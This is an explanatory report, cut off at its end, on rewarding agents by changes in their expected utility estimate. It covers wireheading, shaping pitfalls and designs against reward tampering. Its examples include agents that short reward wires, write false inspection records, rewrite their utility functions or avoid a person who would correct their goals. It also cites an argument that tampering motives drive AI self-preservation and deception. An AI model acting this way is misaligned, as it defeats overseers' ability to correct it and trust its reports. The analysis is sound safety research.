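# Rewarding an agent by the change in its own expected utility estimate

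## What are reward, utility and an expected utility estimate?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as winning a game of chess or steering a robot through a building. Its designer has to express the goal in a form the program can use. In reinforcement learning, one of the main ways of doing this, the agent receives a stream of numbers from outside, high when things go well and low when they go badly. Another way, from decision theory, is to give the agent a rule for scoring outcomes and let it estimate how its plans are likely to turn out. A belief-change reward combines the two by giving the agent a number at every step, equal to the rise or fall in its own estimate of how well things will end.

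### The reward signal and wireheading

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning gives the standard account in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, an agent receives some information about the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. It aims to maximize its total reward over the long run, even if that means giving up some reward now. One of the chapter's examples is an office robot that collects empty soda cans. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. When the battery is low, the robot can keep searching, wait for someone to bring it a can, or return to its base to recharge, and these two rewards make some choices better than others.

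The agent often sees only part of the state. The part it sees is called an observation, and its history is the record of all its actions and observations so far.

Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward only the result they want. A chess program should receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. If it were also rewarded for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture them even when that loses the game. But even a well-chosen reward has to reach the agent through a reward channel, such as a sensor or a person pressing a button. Their textbook counts this channel as part of the environment and assumes that the agent cannot change it at will. That assumption is safe for a program that can only move chess pieces, but much less safe for a capable system that can act on the machinery around it.

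*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that earns a reward of 1 for winning. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one could instead alter its sensor to report a win every time, whatever the position on the board. Gaining reward by taking control of the reward channel instead of doing the task is called wireheading. The name goes back to a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward center of its brain. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) takes this experiment as the original case.

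*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes in a reward. The program that captures pieces and loses is also reward hacking, but its sensor works correctly, and its designer can fix the problem by choosing a better reward. No choice of reward will help with the altered sensor, because the program never has to earn the reward. That problem requires a design in which the agent does not control its own reward signal.

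In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider an idealized agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and might have access to a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its own inputs before they arrive. If the agent expects an average reward of r from doing its job, it will use the box at the latest when its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r). This threshold is about 0.67 for an agent that expects 0.5 and 0.91 for one that expects 0.9, so on this bound, agents that expect less reward from their jobs need less confidence that the box exists. Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy simulation with 20 states to choose from, and their reward-maximizing agent always picked a state in which its sensor showed the top reward. The simulation is more a check on the algebra than evidence about real machines, but the algebra is hard to dispute,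 because a faked reward is as good as an earned one if reward is all that counts.

### Utility, belief and a robot with a pump

In standard reinforcement learning, the reward signal both teaches the agent and serves as its goal. De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that in people and animals, the signal that teaches is distinct from the goal. On this view, a reward signal is evidence about value, much as the image on the retina is evidence about distance. A manufactured reward is then like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source.

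A utility function makes a similar separation for artificial agents. It assigns each possible outcome or history a number for how good it is. *Utility versus Reward function* contrasts utility with reward on this point, since an agent receives reward during its history but never receives utility. Its actions only change how probable good outcomes are. A chess program that assigns a utility of 1 to winning positions aims for a winning position on the board, regardless of its sensor readings. The observation-utility agent builds on this by using its current utility function to score the futures it predicts.

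The drawback is that an agent often cannot observe outcomes. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. She may never see the result, so she can act only on an estimate of it. The same is true of the robot in the next example, which this report uses from here on.

The robot must repair a water pump. Utility is 1 if the pump works at the end and 0 if it does not. The chance that the pump works is 0.2 before the repair and 0.8 after it. The robot cannot inspect the pump directly. It has only a gauge that reads "good" or "bad" and is right 90% of the time, whether the pump works or not.

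The robot's beliefs about the pump are probabilities, stored as a table of numbers inside a program. Calling them beliefs implies nothing about an inner life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two rules that most theorists in this tradition accept. The first is that, at any single moment, the probabilities of the separate possibilities must not be negative and must add up to 1. Just after the repair, before the robot has looked at the gauge, there are four possibilities.

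| | Gauge reads good | Gauge reads bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump works | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Pump does not work | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

Each entry is a simple product. The pump works with probability 0.8, and the gauge then reads "good" with probability 0.9, which gives 0.72.

The second rule concerns change. When evidence arrives, the robot sets every possibility that conflicts with it to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. Suppose the gauge reads "good". The whole "bad" column drops out, leaving 0.72 and 0.02, which together make 0.74. Dividing both by 0.74 gives a probability of 0.973 that the pump works and 0.027 that it does not. Bayes' rule packs the same calculation into one line:

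P(works | good) = P(good | works) × P(works) / P(good) = 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.74 = 0.973

If the gauge reads "bad" instead, the remaining entries are 0.08 and 0.18, and the probability that the pump works falls to 0.08 / 0.26, or 0.308. The bad reading changes the probability more than the good one does (0.492 against 0.173) because the robot already expected a good reading. The probability is still higher than the 0.2 it was before the repair, so one bad reading from an imperfect gauge doesn't cancel the whole increase from the repair.

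An agent's update rule is the procedure that turns new observations into new beliefs. This robot uses Bayes' rule, which is a way to revise an old belief but doesn't supply the 0.8 the robot had before it looked. That number might come from a record of past repairs or from a designer's guess, and philosophers still argue over what makes one starting point better than another. One practical test is whether the number is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the thing turns out true. The 0.8 is calibrated if about eight in ten pumps work after a repair like this one. The pump example assumes that the starting numbers are right, but a real robot's might be wrong.

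### The expected utility estimate as a reward

An agent with a utility function and a set of probabilities can combine them into a single figure. The formula, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives it, multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

In one lottery, half the tickets pay $100, two in ten pay $200 and three in ten pay $300. For someone whose utility is the number of dollars won, a ticket's expected utility is 50 + 40 + 90 = 180, although no ticket pays $180. For the robot after the repair, the expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. This equals the probability of success only because the two utilities are 1 and 0. If a pump that works but leaks had a utility of 0.5, the expected utility would differ from the probability of success.

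The agent's current value of this average is its expected utility estimate, written E_t[U], where t is the time step. The estimate depends on what the robot believes and can be anything between 0 and 1, whereas utility itself depends on the pump and is either 1 or 0 at the end. Two robots with different gauges could therefore have different but reasonable estimates for the same pump.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* goes further and treats the estimate as more basic than utility. It argues that an agent need not be able to calculate the utility of a whole world, so long as it can revise its expectations. Suppose a button is worth 10 if the agent ever pushes it and −10 if it never does. However long the agent has waited, it might still push the button later, so no finite wait can show that the utility is −10. The agent can still hold a probability that it will eventually push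 the button, and its estimate falls with each day that passes without a push. Agents may not need utility functions this awkward, but even in practice, the pump robot may leave the site without learning whether its repair worked, and it still has an estimate at every step.

A designer can therefore use that estimate to pay the robot. The proposal is to give it, at each step, the change in its estimate since the step before:

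reward at time t = E_t[U] − E_(t−1)[U]

When the gauge reads "good", the robot receives 0.973 − 0.8, or 0.173. When it reads "bad", the robot receives 0.308 − 0.8, or −0.492. This is the belief-change reward. A designer could instead use the estimate itself as the reward, which is one kind of belief-level reward and would create quite different incentives. The robot would then receive 0.308 even after a bad reading, and a robot that stayed confident would receive nearly the full amount at every step without doing any more work on the pump.

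The belief-change reward is meant to give the robot feedback at every step without an external reward signal that it could seize. If the robot's beliefs are sound, its total reward should also track the utility its designer had in mind. The method puts the accuracy of those beliefs at risk, because a fault in the update rule that raised the estimate would earn the robot as much reward as a repair, even if the pump stayed broken.

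## How is the reward calculated, and does it add up to eventual utility?

A belief-change reward equals the change in the agent's utility estimate, while a belief-level reward equals the estimate itself. Their totals soon diverge when a program gives the reward at every step. Suppose the pump robot repairs the pump, sees the gauge read "good" and then waits for two steps.

| Step | Estimate afterwards | Belief-change reward | Belief-level reward |
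|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| Gauge reads good | 0.973 | 0.173 | 0.973 |
| Wait | 0.973 | 0 | 0.973 |
| Wait | 0.973 | 0 | 0.973 |
| Total | | 0.773 | 3.719 |

A robot rewarded for the level of its estimate therefore gains from staying at the site as long as possible. It also gains from raising its estimate early. Suppose a job lasts ten steps and the robot has time for only one of two repairs. A quick patch takes one step and gives the pump a 0.6 chance of working. An overhaul takes six steps and gives it a 0.95 chance. In both cases the estimate stays at 0.2 until the repair is finished. The total belief-change reward is higher for the overhaul, at 0.75 against 0.4. The total belief-level reward is higher for the patch, at 6.0 against 5.75, because the patch raises the estimate five steps sooner. The pump's owner, who cares only whether it works at the end, would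 want the overhaul.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how rewarding a step towards a goal can stop an agent from pursuing the goal. In its example, the agent gets a reward of 0 per step in the first state, −1 in the second, and a large amount M in the third, which is the real goal. The agent can reach the goal only through the second state, and afterwards it returns to the first, where it usually has to spend a long time. The second state is valuable because it leads to the goal. But if a designer gives the agent a reward of M/20 for each step there, its best plan is to stay there forever. Its true average reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible. The paper proves that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect when M is large enough and the delay long enough. The value in the example is a person's anticipation,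 not the agent's own estimate, but a belief-level reward has the same fault of repeatedly rewarding the agent for being close to success. A belief-change reward would reward the agent once for arriving in the second state and give it nothing for staying.

### The sum of the changes

Writing E_t for E_t[U], the belief-change rewards over T steps are:

(E_1 − E_0) + (E_2 − E_1) + … + (E_T − E_(T−1)) = E_T − E_0

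Every estimate except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out of the total reward. The robot's total of 0.773 is its last estimate, 0.973, minus its first, 0.2.

If the agent learns the outcome, its last estimate equals the actual utility. Suppose an inspector opens the pump and shows the robot the result. The robot's total reward is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if the pump works and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 if it doesn't, which is the utility minus a constant. Without an inspector, the total can be wrong in individual cases. In two cases out of a hundred, the gauge reads "good" on a broken pump, and the robot receives 0.773 for a failed repair.

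These errors cancel on average because of a rule in probability theory, the law of iterated expectations. It holds that the average of an agent's next estimate, weighted by how probable each observation is, equals its present estimate. After the repair, the robot expects a good reading with probability 0.74 and a bad one with probability 0.26:

0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80

The two new estimates came from dividing by 0.74 and 0.26 in Bayes' rule. Multiplying by the same numbers undoes the division and leaves 0.72 and 0.08, the probabilities of the two ways the pump can work.

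The same reasoning covers a whole policy, which is a rule for choosing an action after each possible history. If an agent follows a policy π to the end, then:

average total reward = average of E_T − E_0 = (expected utility under π) − E_0

E_0 is the agent's estimate before it acts, so no policy can change it. The policy with the highest average total reward therefore also has the highest expected utility. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* reaches the same conclusion about expected utility for a closely related reward. It does not reach that conclusion about regret, which is the shortfall against an agent that knows its environment from the start.

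### Four conditions

The result depends on one fixed model, Bayesian updating, no discounting and rewards that continue until the end. A fixed model means that the agent uses the same probabilities to predict its observations as it does to interpret them, and the same utility function throughout. The result guarantees the best policy according to the agent's model. For the policy to actually be best, the model must also be correct. For example, if the gauge is stuck on "good", the robot's first look gives a reward of 0.173 whatever the state of the pump.

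Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) discuss this worry for agents that cannot observe their state directly. At each step, the agent receives a belief-level reward, which is the average of the ordinary reward over all the states it might be in. This suits tasks in which good states actually give reward at every step. They concede that the agent seems to be rewarded "for merely believing that it is in good states", but reply that the state estimator, which updates the agent's beliefs, uses a correct model of the world, so the average equals the true expected reward. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman add that the agent cannot purposely delude itself because of how they build the estimator. Both answers are sound when the designer supplies a correct model and no action can alter the estimator.

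Bayesian updating matters because the rewards from good and bad readings cancel on average only if the robot responds fully to each. If it responds fully to good readings but moves only half as far as it should after bad ones, the average reward per look is 0.74 × 0.173 − 0.26 × 0.246 = 0.064. The robot would then gain reward by checking the gauge, even though checking repairs nothing.

The program must keep giving rewards until the end, because an action after the last reward doesn't change the total, however much good or harm it does. A robot whose rewards stopped after the repair would lose nothing by damaging the pump on its way out. The program must also give a reward at every step. If it skipped some after bad readings, the sum would leave out those falls in the estimate and the robot's total reward would be too high. Discounting breaks the sum in a different way, and the algebra for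 that comes after reward shaping below.

### What repairing and looking earn

Repairing the pump raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.8, so the reward is 0.6. Looking at the gauge afterwards gives a reward of 0.173 with probability 0.74 and −0.492 with probability 0.26. The expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.128, so the average reward for looking is 0. The robot is therefore rewarded for changing the pump's condition, but has no reason to collect or avoid readings for their own sake.

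But a reading can still be useful if the robot can act on it. Suppose each repair fixes three out of four broken pumps and doesn't affect working ones, which raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.8. If the gauge then reads "bad", a second repair raises the estimate from 0.308 to 0.827 and earns 0.519. The robot expects a bad reading 26% of the time, so the option to look and then repair again is worth 0.26 × 0.519, or 0.135. The reward comes with the second repair, so only a robot that plans at least two steps ahead will recognize that looking is useful.

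*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the value of information similarly, as the extra reward an ideal agent can expect because of what it has learned. A television that flips channels at random gives an agent plenty of information, but that information has no value if it doesn't help the agent act better. Some methods that reward agents for encountering the unexpected leave them stuck watching it. The belief-change reward avoids this particular problem because channels that have no bearing on utility don't change the agent's utility estimate.

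### Estimates that already assume good action

So far, the robot has estimated utility as if no further work will be done on the pump. It could instead take its own future actions into account. Suppose there is time for one repair and the robot fully expects to make it. Its estimate is then 0.8 from the start. If it makes the repair, the estimate stays at 0.8 and the reward is 0. If it misses the chance, the estimate drops to 0.2 and the reward is −0.6.

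Repairing is still 0.6 better than not repairing, so the incentive is the same and only the zero point has moved. When an estimate assumes the best possible future actions, the best action earns 0 on average and anything worse earns less. A perfect agent's total reward over a whole job would therefore average 0, which a designer shouldn't mistake for failure.

Reinforcement learning uses almost the same quantity. Many of its methods learn a value function V(s), which estimates the total reward still to come from a state s. After each step, they calculate the temporal-difference error, which Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives as:

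δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is the reward for the step and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. If the step brings no reward and γ is 1, the error is V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t), the change in the agent's estimate. In temporal-difference learning, the agent uses the error to correct V, and the outside rewards r_t tie V to what actually happens. With a belief-change reward, the agent instead tries to maximize the change in its estimate, and nothing in the formula comes from outside the agent.

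The average of this error for an action is the action's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s. A positive advantage means that the action is better than what the agent usually does there. If the robot makes its estimate assuming that it will keep behaving as usual, the average belief-change reward for an action equals this advantage.

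This also explains why a designer might reward every step even though the total depends only on the first and last estimates. Zhang mentions coding agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (chunks of text) per task. If the only reward comes at the end, a wrong move on turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct moves after it. A change in the estimate can show which turn caused the failure. RUDDER, a similar method from 2019, trains a model to predict the final reward from an incomplete record of the task, then credits each step with the change in the prediction. That model learns from real final rewards, which a belief-change reward does not require.

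### Potential-based reward shaping

Reward shaping adds a bonus to the task's own reward so that the agent learns faster, but a badly chosen bonus can change what the agent learns to do. Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give a small example with four positions in a row before a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If a designer adds 3 for each move forward, a step forward and a step back together give 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can get more total reward by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

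The remedy is to charge 3 for each move back. The round trip then earns 2 − 4 = −2, exactly what it earned without any bonus. In effect, the designer has given the four positions scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and paid the agent for changes in its score. Such a score is called a potential, written Φ(s), and the general form of the bonus is:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the move and s′ the state after it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a bonus of this form never changes which policies are best. They also proved a converse: any other kind of bonus might lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

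The proof uses the same cancellation as before. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the potential is 0 wherever the task ends, only −Φ(s_0) remains, which depends on where the agent started, not on what it did. The bonuses therefore lower the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

The final potential must be zero when a task can end in several different states. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one. Any potential left at the end stays in the total and can make one ending look better than another.

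If the agent has no task reward, however, this zero leaves it nothing to learn. Suppose the robot receives only the shaping bonus, with its estimate as the potential and no discounting. It gets 0.6 for the repair and 0.173 for the good reading, then loses 0.973 when the job ends, for a total of −0.2. If it does nothing, it loses 0.2 at the end, so the total is again −0.2. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes a similar point about tasks that give reward only at a goal, where every finite attempt that misses the goal has the same total.

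An inspector's verdict would restore the incentive. If the robot receives U from the inspector at the end, in addition to the shaping bonus, the total is U − 0.2. A belief-change reward on its own adds up to E_T − 0.2. The robot's last estimate replaces the inspector's verdict, so any error in that estimate carries into the total. By contrast, shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged however wrong the potential is, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out.

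A bad potential can still slow learning down. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several standard learning methods, shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial guesses about the value of its actions. Good guesses give the agent a head start, but it has to correct wrong ones through experience. The equivalence is less exact with neural networks. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cites experiments in which adding a constant to every potential changed how well shaping worked, although in theory it should make no difference.

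The original theorem covers potentials that depend on the state of the world, but the robot's estimate depends on what it has observed. Lidayan and colleagues allow potentials that depend on the agent's whole history, which includes its observations. They prove that such a bonus doesn't change which way of learning and acting is best on average across the environments the agent might face. Their proof also assumes that the bonus is added to a task reward.

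Potentials may change during training, but the program then has to keep careful records. Bahrpeyma warns against recalculating only one half of a stored difference. If a newer version of the model recalculates E_t while the old E_(t−1) stays in the record, neighboring terms no longer cancel. A belief-change reward must therefore use the same number for the estimate at the end of one step and at the start of the next.

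### Discounting, and paying only for rises

Many reinforcement learning methods use a discount factor below 1. If a program pays the plain change E_t − E_(t−1) and the agent discounts its rewards, the total becomes:

γ^(T−1)E_T − E_0 + (1 − γ)(E_1 + γE_2 + … + γ^(T−2)E_(T−1))

The last part is a belief-level reward, given at every step before the end with a weight that shrinks over time. Discounting therefore brings back the preference for early confidence. With γ = 0.8, the quick patch earns 0.4 on the first step. The overhaul earns 0.75 on the sixth, which is worth only 0.246 after discounting, so the robot chooses the patch. Discounting also makes the penalty for a fall in the estimate smaller if the fall comes later.

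If the reward is instead γE_t − E_(t−1), as in potential-based shaping, the middle terms cancel again. The total is then γ^T E_T − E_0, and the overhaul scores higher in a job of fixed length. In a task that never ends, γ^T shrinks towards zero and the last estimate no longer affects the total, so the agent learns nothing from this reward alone.

A designer might also reward rises in the estimate and ignore falls, perhaps to avoid discouraging the agent from trying things. Looking at the gauge after the repair then earns 0.173 with probability 0.74 and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.128, even though looking doesn't help the pump. From an estimate of p, a look earns 0.8p(1 − p) on average. This is greatest at p = 0.5 and zero only when the robot is certain, so the robot has a reason to stay uncertain.

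The agent has an even stronger reason to undo its own work. If it loosens a valve, its estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.2 without a penalty, and repairing the pump again earns another 0.6. It can repeat this for as long as the job lasts. When falls count in full, each round earns a net reward of 0. The same arithmetic applies to any scheme that clips negative changes to zero, including those in language-model training.

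Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 while training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. In the passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

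## Why does an observation-utility agent have no reason to seize its reward channel?

Even a reward that counts falls in full would not stop a capable agent from altering the program that sends it. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a design that removes the motive for doing so, because the agent never works for a signal. It predicts whole histories of actions and observations, up to some final step. It then scores each history with a utility function and picks the action with the highest expected score:

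chosen action = the a that maximizes Σ_h P(h | past, a) × U(h)

Here h runs over the possible histories, and P(h | past, a) is the probability of h given what has happened so far and the action a. Dewey called this agent an observation-utility maximizer.

Suppose the pump robot can repair the pump or wait, and then reads the gauge. Let U(h) be the probability that the pump works, given the history h. The expected value of U after a repair is 0.80, as before. If the robot waits, a good reading has probability 0.26 and makes U 0.692, while a bad reading makes U 0.027, so the expected value is 0.20. The robot therefore repairs the pump, and the calculation uses no reward signal.

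### Three quantities an agent could maximize

A designer could have an agent judge a plan π by any of these quantities:

- E_t[r_(t+1) + … + r_T | π], the total signal it expects to receive
- E_t[U | π], its present estimate of utility if it follows the plan
- E_t[E_T[U] | π], its present expectation of the estimate it will hold at the end

All three use the agent's present beliefs to predict the future, but one predicts signals, another predicts the outcome, and the last predicts a later opinion about the outcome.

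Suppose the robot has a reward wire that carries 1 when the gauge reads "good" and 0 when it reads "bad". The robot has time for one action, and then it reads the gauge and receives one signal. It can repair the pump. It can short the wire so that it always carries 1, which leaves the gauge unaffected. Or it can write a false record into its own memory that an inspector opened the pump and found it working.

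| Plan | Expected signal | Present estimate of utility | Expected later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the pump | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Short the reward wire | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Store a false inspection record | 0.26 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

A robot that maximizes its reward signal shorts the wire that carries it. The advantage grows with time, since a shorted wire produces reward at every step, whether or not there is a pump to repair. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that this advantage would also give a capable system reason to preserve itself and deceive people, because anyone who discovered the tampering might undo it. On that argument, the prospect of tampering later is enough to affect how the system behaves now.

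The observation-utility agent repairs the pump. It can predict just as well that a shorted wire would carry 1, but it gives that fact no weight. The agent predicts that if it shorted the wire, the pump probably wouldn't work, and it scores that future 0.20.

A robot that maximizes its later estimate also gains nothing by shorting the wire, because it would remember doing so and would learn nothing from the signal. But it prefers the false record to the repair, because the program that later reads the record cannot detect that the inspection never took place. A robot given the belief-change reward has the same preference. Its expected total reward is the last column minus the starting estimate of 0.2, or 0.6 for the repair, 0 for the wire and 0.8 for the false record.

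The last two columns agree for the repair and the wire because of the law of iterated expectations. They differ for the false record because the final estimate no longer reflects what really happened. So an agent given a belief-change reward makes the same choices as an observation-utility agent only as long as it can trust its later beliefs. False observations or an altered update rule would make those beliefs as unreliable as a false memory would.

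### Agents that can rewrite their own utility function

A later estimate also depends on the utility function the agent holds by then. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can replace their utility function at any step. One example is a chess program that submits moves as text and whose utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface also lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

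Whether the program uses the command depends on how it values the future. If u_k is the utility function the agent holds at step k, and γ the discount factor, a "hedonistic" agent adds up:

u_(t+1)(history to step t) + γ u_(t+2)(history to step t + 1) + …

The agent scores each part of the future with the function it will hold at that point. Replacing that function with the constant 1 gives a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. No plan can score higher, so the hedonistic chess program submits the command to replace its function and then has no reason to play well.

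A "realistic" agent instead uses its present utility function, u_t, to evaluate every later step, and it predicts how it would act if that function changed. The realistic chess program predicts that with a constant utility function it would value all moves equally and lose more games. Those losses have low utility under its present function, so it leaves the command alone. Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that if an agent starts with a policy that is optimal by the realistic measure, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal under its original utility function. The agent won't adopt a policy that would act worse after some observation, because adopting it would have a lower value under the agent's present function.

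Both conditions are necessary. An agent that uses its present utility function but ignores how a change would affect its own behavior is indifferent to self-modification, so it might rewrite itself badly by accident or damage its own circuits. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, which is a strong assumption for a system that has to learn about its own workings.

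A drawback of scoring the future with the present function is that the realistic agent has a reason to resist correction if its designers made a mistake in that function. The advice to use the present function also does not carry over directly to value learners. A delivery drone that expects to learn what its owner wants may have to judge its actions by the function it will hold later, as *Value learners and wireheading* argues.

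### The same change in reinforcement learning

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can adopt this approach if its program has access to the reward function itself, and not just to the numbers that come out of it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the method current-reward-function optimization and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs. Let S_t be the state at step t and Θ_t the settings of the reward function at that step. At step k, an ordinary agent tries to maximize:

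R(S_(k+1); Θ_(k+1)) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

The modified agent maximizes:

R(S_(k+1); Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

The modified version changes only the subscript on Θ. In the ordinary version, the agent can raise the total by altering the settings that will apply later. The modified version scores every future state with the current settings, which are already fixed when the agent takes its next action.

The test case is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its task is to gather diamonds, but the settings initially reward rocks by mistake. Passing a person standing on the grid corrects the settings. The agent can also flip them by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary agent's best plan is to make rocks and diamonds each worth +1 and then collect both.

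Agents that score the future with their current settings leave those squares alone, but they can differ in how they treat the person. One version takes into account that a correction would change its later behavior, which would be a loss by its current settings, so it avoids the person and gathers rocks. The other plans as though it will keep pursuing its current goal even if its settings change, so it has no reason to avoid the person. It receives the correction and gathers diamonds. A designer has to choose between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets people change it.

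These results rest on assumptions that could fail in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect it, for instance, an agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. An agent that plans around changes to its goal might also alter the settings to learn something useful about the world from the user's reaction.

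Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report an experiment with a similar grid in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, where the agent can push around the words that describe the reward. There are more rocks than diamonds, so an ordinary agent soon learned to change the description and collect rocks. The modified agent did not tamper, and it received less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. It had learned separate estimates for rocks and diamonds, and it maximized whichever one the current description specified. The world was very small and the experimenters told the agent how to read the description, so the experiment shows that the method can work, but not how to supply a readable reward function for a harder task.

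*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) builds this idea into practical algorithms that learn from stored experience, and applies it beyond direct tampering with rewards or sensors. In its experiments, the method reached the best possible returns in settings where a rival approach often could not both avoid reward hacking and learn the best policy.

### Is the calculator just another channel?

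Dewey's paper met an objection almost at once. When Tyler (2011) posted its abstract to an internet newsgroup under the heading *Learning What to Value*, Curt Welch replied that any real observation-utility agent needs hardware to calculate expected value. Welch argued that such an agent is two machines, one that calculates a value and another that picks actions to maximize the output of that calculation. The output is then a reward signal like any other, and a sufficiently intelligent agent will consider seizing the hardware that produces it. Calling the hardware part of the agent instead of part of its environment doesn't change whether the agent can alter it.

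Tyler agreed in part, expecting such systems to wirehead unless their designers took special care. But Tyler saw some advantage in building the evaluation into the agent, because the designer can then write in the goal directly, whereas an agent with an outside critic has to work out the goal from the critic's signal.

Dewey answered that an observation-utility agent tries to bring about futures that its current utility function scores highly, rather than futures to which it will later assign a high utility. Suppose the pump robot considers overwriting its calculator so that it always outputs 1. The robot predicts that this would lead to a future with an output of 1 and an unrepaired pump. It evaluates that future with its current calculator, which gives it 0.20. Repairing the pump scores 0.80, so the robot prefers the repair.

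*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the same point with a box inside the agent that issues rewards. Even if the box is intelligent and punishes attempts to modify it, an agent that aims for a high output from the box will still have a motive to take control of it. If the agent instead uses the box to evaluate the expected outcomes of its plans, the box also evaluates any plan to hack it, and gives that plan a low score.

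In this framework, a reward is a signal that arrives with the agent's observations, and its sender might be tricked or replaced. Defining the reward at the last step as the agent's expected utility, and every earlier reward as 0, therefore doesn't rescue the objection. A reward maximizer with these rewards chooses the same actions as the observation-utility agent, so the two seem to be the same thing. But these rewards exist only in the designer's definition, so there is no sender or channel for the agent to tamper with.

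Dewey's reply refutes the claim that every agent of this kind must wirehead, but designers might still build something like Welch's two-part machine, and a belief-change reward makes that quite likely. Suppose a program calculates E_t[U] − E_(t−1)[U], stores the result, and uses a standard learning algorithm to train a policy that makes the stored number large. The stored number is now a signal, and a policy that learns to write to that memory location will be reinforced for it. Having a utility function in the program does not prevent this. It depends on whether the program uses the function to compare predicted futures before acting or only to compute rewards afterwards.

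Welch allowed that in some designs the reward value might be so entangled with the rest of the machinery that an agent could not seize it without first breaking itself. That would be a practical obstacle, but the agent would still have a motive to seize the reward.

### Any agent can be written in this form

The argument so far assumes that the utility function does not itself favor seizing the channel. Dewey proved that the definition cannot guarantee this. Take any agent A whose next action is a fixed function of its history so far, and define:

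U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one A would have taken, and 0 otherwise

An agent that maximizes this U behaves exactly like A. If A is a robot that shorts its reward wire at the first opportunity, then U is highest for histories in which the robot does so, and the matching observation-utility agent also shorts the wire. Dewey concluded that observation-utility agents share no characteristic behavior, because every agent is one.

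This utility function is contrived because it contains a complete copy of the agent it imitates, and nobody would write it down as a goal. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect a sensible utility function to favor tampering. But a designer still cannot cite the agent's form as evidence of safety, because the form only removes the motive of seizing the channel to increase the number received. It leaves every motive that the utility function supplies.

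The same construction can also serve a useful purpose. An agent may get a high reward by feeding false information to a sound reward function, for example by taping a picture of a diamond over its camera. One remedy that Everitt and colleagues discuss in their 2021 paper is a history-based reward function, which takes in the whole record of actions and observations and not just the latest observation:

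R_t = R(O_1, A_1, …, O_t, A_t)

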